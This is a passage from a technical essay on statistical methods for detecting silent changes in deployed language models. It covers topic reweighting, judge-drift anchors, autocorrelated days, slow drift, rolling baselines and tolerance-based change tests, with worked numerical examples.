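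Shuffling whole days instead of hours would preserve this dependence, but it would bring back the shortage of observations. With two days after the change, the record would have to cover 39 days before a p-value could fall below 1/730. The auditor can use the baseline to check whether this precaution is necessary. If the hours are independent, the variance of the daily averages should be about 1/24 of the variance of single responses. If it is much larger, the auditor has to treat each day, rather than each hour, as one observation.

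## Separating model changes from changes in users, judges and slow drift

Fixed prompts keep the questions constant. In a log, users choose the questions, and a metric can move simply because they ask different ones. Let $f_t(x)$ be the average value of a metric when the model receives prompt x on day t, and let $P_t(x)$ be that prompt's share of the day's traffic. The daily average is then

$$M_t=\sum_x P_t(x)\,f_t(x).$$

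A silent change alters how the model responds, while a school holiday or a new group of customers alters the inputs it receives. Both can shift the daily averages, so an alarm from a test that uses only those averages could mean either.

Suppose the developer's users ask about two topics, coding and health, and the model refuses health questions more often.

| Situation | Coding | Health | Overall refusal rate |
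|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% of chats, 2% refused | 20% of chats, 12% refused | 4% |
| More health questions, same model | 70% of chats, 2% refused | 30% of chats, 12% refused | 5% |
| More health questions, new model | 70% of chats, 1.6% refused | 30% of chats, 9.6% refused | 4% |

In the second row, the model is the same but the overall refusal rate rises by one percentage point. That is two standard deviations if the rate's day-to-day standard deviation is 0.5 points. In the third row, the new model refuses a fifth less often on both topics, but the overall rate stays the same.

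A shift in traffic also looks like the kind of change VC* suits best. Moving 10% of chats from coding to health shifts every metric by a tenth of the difference between the two topics, so length, tone and vocabulary would all move a little, in the same direction every day.

What users ask for does change. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in November to 19% in February. The average economic value of the work fell slightly because people asked more personal questions about sports, products and home maintenance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares samples from a collection of a million real prompts. On a similarity score where values near zero mean a large shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and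 prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. The paper also reports large losses in performance, but these come from comparing models fine-tuned on different prompts, so they don't show how much a fixed model's metrics would change.

Harder prompts can trigger an alarm without any change to the model. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a small question-answering model stayed the same, but at step 200 it began receiving questions it couldn't answer, and the monitors raised alarms about its error rate. Such an alarm is useful because users are getting worse answers, but restoring an older version of the model wouldn't help.

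### Holding the traffic constant

The developer can compute every metric separately for each topic, which also exposes changes that an overall average dilutes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked topics separately did. But splitting 50 metrics across two topics produces 100 metrics, still with only 30 days of data, and each average is based on fewer chats. If 200 of 1,000 daily chats were about health, the refusal rate for those chats would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

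Reweighting keeps the number of metrics at 50. The developer averages each metric within each topic, then combines the topics using their baseline shares instead of the current ones. In the second row of the table, this gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, which removes the false signal. Reweighting also adds sampling noise, because each chat on a topic that has become rare counts for more. If chats vary equally in both topics and the health share rises from 20% to 30%, the reweighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of 95% of the chats. If the share instead falls to 2%, it is only as precise as an ordinary average of 38% of them. Reweighting can't handle a topic that didn't exist in the baseline, and it misses shifts within a topic, such as a move from questions about colds to questions about drug doses.

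*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) automates the distinction for models that predict an outcome, such as sepsis. One monitor compares each new prediction error with the errors in a calibration sample and applies a betting-based test to the resulting p-values. A second monitor watches only the inputs. If patients become somewhat younger, the method reweights the calibration sample to match and raises no alarm. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the errors grow although the patients' ages haven't changed, which points to a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. The method requires the true outcomes. A developer could adapt it by training a classifier on baseline chats to predict from the prompt whether the model will refuse. The true outcome would then be whether the model refused, which the log already records.

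Sending the model a small, fixed set of prompts removes the effect of traffic completely, as in the log probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues. Measuring a 4% refusal rate with a standard error of 0.5 points takes up to about 1,500 replies a day, or fewer if the model treats each prompt consistently. The developer also has to start sending the prompts before the change, because the old model can't be queried afterward, whereas stratifying and reweighting work on old logs.

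Some of the fixed prompts can serve as controls. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, built 99 simulated members of Congress, each a language model with access to one member's tweets. They questioned the models twice a year from 2018 to 2024 about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. The candy questions measured drift unrelated to opinions, such as changes in writing style. Changes clustered around the pandemic for the health questions (p = 0.014), less clearly for politics (p = 0.11) and not detectably for candy (p = 0.956). The first two p-values are only weak evidence that health and politics differed, since comparing them would need its own test. A developer who suspects that a model has a new safety policy could similarly check whether refusals rose on sensitive prompts but not on recipes.

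Users change what they ask in response to the model's answers, but all these remedies treat traffic as independent of the model. If people stop asking questions that the new model refuses, the overall refusal rate returns to normal within days. Reweighting to the old mix of topics reveals the change only while some people still ask those questions.

### When the judge changes

Many behavioural metrics come from a second model, called a judge, that scores the replies. The judge can change silently too. Li's solution is to use anchors, which are replies that people scored before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. The anchors and their human scores stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can come only from the judge.

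The anchor monitor rescales each gap to a number g between 0 and 1 and compares it with $g_0$, the average gap of the original judge over all anchors. It then places a bet:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}\left[1\pm\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i)\right].$$

For each scoring criterion, one bet wins if the judge becomes harsher and another wins if it becomes more lenient. With five criteria there are ten bets, and the monitor raises an alarm when any bet has grown to 100 times its initial stake. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 10%.

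Meanwhile, a main monitor tracks the live replies. A cheap judge scores all of them, a strong judge scores 30%, and the monitor raises an alarm if quality on any topic falls too far. If the anchors also raise an alarm, either before the main monitor does or within a set number of replies afterwards (the guard window), the method attributes the alarm to a change in the judge, and otherwise to a change in the system.

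Li tested this on 1,498 assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. In one version, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and raised most scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the same judge received stricter instructions, which lowered most scores. The table counts the runs with the correct verdict when only the judge changed.

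| Change to the judge | Anchors | Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 50, one per 20 items | – | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| New version | 200, one per 5 items | 300 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one per 5 items | 50 | 50 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one per 5 items | 300 | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The result of 60 out of 60 probably includes two alarms that came before the change, because Li's comparison with other detectors, which apparently excludes such alarms, gives 97% for the same setting. No run wrongly attributed the change to the system, but the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor only detects falling scores, so it was unlikely to raise an alarm. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores that the main monitor uses. Including runs in which the system also got worse, the verdict on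 HelpSteer2 was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs with the wide guard window.

The anchors have to produce evidence faster than the main monitor. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 anchors, one per 20 items, the main monitor usually raised an alarm long before the anchors did. In 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, the change was wrongly attributed to the system.

Li also ran the method that the paper calls standard in industry, which repeats a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window of anchor scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. About 27 independent tests at the 5% level would have the same 75% chance of at least one false alarm. The betting monitor raised a false alarm in 3% of streams. A Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, also had few false alarms after careful calibration, but on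 HelpSteer2 it detected the new judge version only 8% of the time.

The recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, while a version that costs 21% as much missed most real declines in quality. The anchors cover all topics together, so they are less sensitive to a judge that changed on only one topic, such as code. If the judge and the system change at the same time, the verdict is "judge", so the developer has to recalibrate before trusting the main monitor again.

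Detecting a change in the judge doesn't require human scores. The monitor compares the new judge's average gap from the human scores with the old judge's on the same anchors, so the human scores cancel out on average. Stored scores from the old judge would work as well. Human scores are still needed to decide which judge is better.

A developer who has kept the chats can also rescore the baseline with the current judge, so that the same judge scores both sides of the comparison. At Li's price for the strong judge, scoring 100 replies from each of 26 baseline days would cost about $4.

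Li's "system" verdict covers both changes in traffic and changes in the model. Telling all three causes apart requires combining several measurements. If the judge scores everything, these measurements respond as follows.

| What changed | Log metrics | Log metrics reweighted by topic | Fixed prompts | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics | move | steady | steady | steady |
| Model | move | move | move | steady |
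| Judge | move | move | move | move |

### Days that are not independent

The shuffling in VC* is valid only if unchanged days are interchangeable. Weekdays and weekends are not, because work-related questions to Claude become less common at weekends, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026). Subtracting a separate mean for each day of the week fixes this, as Martin and colleagues did with their smartphone data. But with a 26-day baseline, each of those means is estimated from three or four days, and the covariance estimate drops from 25 degrees of freedom to 19.

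A model's performance on a fixed prompt may follow a weekly cycle even when its version stays the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no trend but attribute 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages to daily and weekly cycles. They suggest that providers may save computation at busy times, and advise researchers to sample whole weeks.

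Their own figures make the cycles doubtful. They tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level and found six significant peaks, when chance alone would produce about four. Their figures also imply a variance of about 0.0069 for the ten-reply averages. Independent replies with the reported standard deviation of 0.26 would give 0.0068, so cycles of any kind could account for little of the variance.

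Removing the weekday pattern doesn't make days independent. A news story or a customer's project can last several days, so neighbouring days remain similar. If the correlation between days is ρ for neighbours, ρ² for days two apart and so on, the variance of an average over n days is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

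The n days are therefore worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the developer's 26 baseline days are worth 14. The formula is too pessimistic for very short periods. It gives 2.2 for the four later days, while the exact figure is 2.6.

Shuffling breaks up these runs of similar days, which makes the null distribution too narrow. For a single metric with ρ = 0.3 and a known baseline, a test of the four-day average at the 5% level has a 12% false-alarm rate. The error grows with the number of metrics because each one adds excess variance. With 50 mutually uncorrelated metrics, all with ρ = 0.3, the joint T² test has a 73% false-alarm rate.

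VC* has the same problem. Its agreement score A adds up the similarity of all pairs of later days. In this example, autocorrelation alone raises A by 55 on average, compared with 27 for the developer's real shift of 0.3 standard deviations. With a threshold that allows for autocorrelation, the T² test's chance of detecting that shift falls from 49% to about 30%.

Shuffling blocks of days would preserve most of the dependence, but 30 days contain only seven blocks of four, so no p-value could fall below 14%. The developer could instead simulate data with the estimated autocorrelation but no model change. This avoids the limit on p-values, but 26 days give only a rough estimate of the autocorrelation, with a standard error of about 0.2.

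### Deployment as a process to control

User feedback adds another kind of dependence. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and get another, so one refusal makes the next more likely. In *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie describes each interaction as a prompt, a response and the feedback that follows, any of which can depend on everything before it. Shuffling the interactions is hard to justify when they can depend on earlier ones in this way.

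Xie argues more broadly that statisticians should treat a deployed model as manufacturers treat a production line. Certifying the model once before release isn't enough, because its users, tools and the documents it retrieves keep changing. The operator should choose a score tied to something that matters, such as human corrections or unsafe replies, estimate its normal behaviour, and monitor it for lasting departures. An alarm should lead to a planned response, such as an audit, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of one feature. Any reliability guarantee based on the old data lapses until the operator re-establishes it.

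The article is a position paper without experiments, but it identifies a gap in VC*, which does nothing beyond raising an alarm. The comparison with manufacturing is limited because the operator of a language model may never have stable conditions in which to collect a reference sample, which a factory can usually arrange.

### When there is no clean period before the change

VC* assumes that the metrics are stable up to some date and shift on that date. Suppose instead that every metric drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The average of days 27 to 30 then differs from the average of days 1 to 26 by 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 standard deviations, the same shift as in the running example. VC* would be as likely to report a change as if the metrics had been stable and then shifted on day 27.

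Looking for a better date doesn't help when the record drifts steadily, because the averages before and after any split differ by half the record's length times the daily drift. An alarm therefore becomes more likely as the record grows, and the date VC* reports is meaningless.

The developer could fit a straight line to the baseline and test for departures from it. But extending the line to the later days adds a lot of uncertainty. With known covariances, this uncertainty cuts the chance of detecting a sudden shift of 0.3 standard deviations from 42% to roughly 25%. The method also works only if the drift continues in a straight line.

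Sometimes the decline starts with the first observation. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three older or smaller models track things such as budgets and warehouse stocks over 100-turn conversations. Accuracy began at about 0.6 but was only about 0.1 from turn 21 onward, even when the questions didn't get harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, accuracy averaged 0.52 to 0.59 higher.

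Şenol tried to calibrate standard change detectors on conversations of constant difficulty. But accuracy collapsed in those conversations too, so for most detector settings no threshold kept the false-alarm rate for accuracy at 5%. Metrics that can be computed without knowing the right answer gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A developer whose 50 metrics measure only style could therefore miss a collapse in correctness.

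This decline happens within a conversation, not over days of deployment, but it can appear in daily averages if conversations get longer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.61 in turns 1 to 5 and 0.25 in turns 6 to 20. If its users moved from five-turn to 20-turn conversations, average accuracy would fall from 0.61 to 0.34 even if the model and topics stayed the same. The developer should therefore also stratify by conversation length.

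Şenol also calculates how large a drop in accuracy must be to be detectable in one conversation. With a starting accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.24. Pooling 18 conversations lowers the detectable drop to 0.05. An analyst with a log of thousands of conversations can pool far more, provided that they compare the same turn numbers.

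Fixed baselines are even harder to justify for agents that learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and updated their memories by asking one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. A control chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned, while a chart that used the latest 200 steps as its baseline stayed mostly within its limits.

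A rolling baseline, by contrast, stops detecting a lasting shift once its window contains only data from after the shift. The new behaviour has become the baseline, so the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues prove this for independent observations and show that a CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same problem. A slow enough change may never trigger an alarm. They conjecture that no monitor can both avoid alarms on all legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful change. Their simulations computed the monitored quantity from the whole record, including later steps, so live monitoring would need a different procedure.

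VC*'s expanding baseline falls between these two. It absorbs a change more slowly than a rolling window, but it still compares learning agents' current behaviour with their earliest behaviour.

### Testing for changes large enough to matter

With enough data, a test for any change at all will eventually raise an alarm, because no deployed system stays exactly the same. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, therefore test whether the mean stays within a tolerance Δ of its value in a training period:

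$$|\mu_t-\mu_1|\le\Delta\quad\text{for all }t.$$

They illustrate the problem with the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes. Four standard monitoring methods, trained on a quiet night, all raised an alarm before any reading left the normal range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. With a tolerance of 4 mmol/L, the new method raised no alarms in the 50-hour record.

The method first divides the data since training into stretches with a constant mean, then compares each stretch with the training period. It allows for any number of changes, including an update followed by a rollback, and for dependence between observations. But it handles only one metric, and although it tolerates later drift, the training period itself must be stable.

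A simpler version for a single planned test shows how a tolerance works. Suppose the developer accepts any change in the refusal rate of up to one percentage point. If days are independent and the day-to-day standard deviation is 0.5 points, the difference between the means of four later days and 26 baseline days has a standard error of 0.27 points. The test raises an alarm if the observed difference exceeds 1 + 1.645 × 0.27, or 1.44 points. If the true change is exactly one point, this test raises an alarm 5% of the time, while an ordinary test would raise one 96% of the time. The test with the tolerance still detects a change of two points 98% of the time.

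The same approach works for 50 metrics through the joint distance, but a tolerance on that distance is hard to justify because it treats a rise in leaked personal data the same as an equally unusual rise in reply length. The developer can instead set a separate tolerance for each metric, with a strict limit for leaks and a loose one for reply length. An e-detector can then signal when a metric exceeds its limit, provided the limit is stated in advance, as with a maximum refusal rate.

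The size of ordinary traffic shifts is a reasonable starting point for Δ. In the two-topic example, moving 10% of chats to health questions raised the refusal rate by one point, so a tolerance of one point would cover that shift. But health makes up only a fifth of baseline traffic, so a model that refuses 17% of health questions instead of 12% would also raise the overall rate by one point and pass. To catch that change, the developer has to apply the tolerance to each topic separately.
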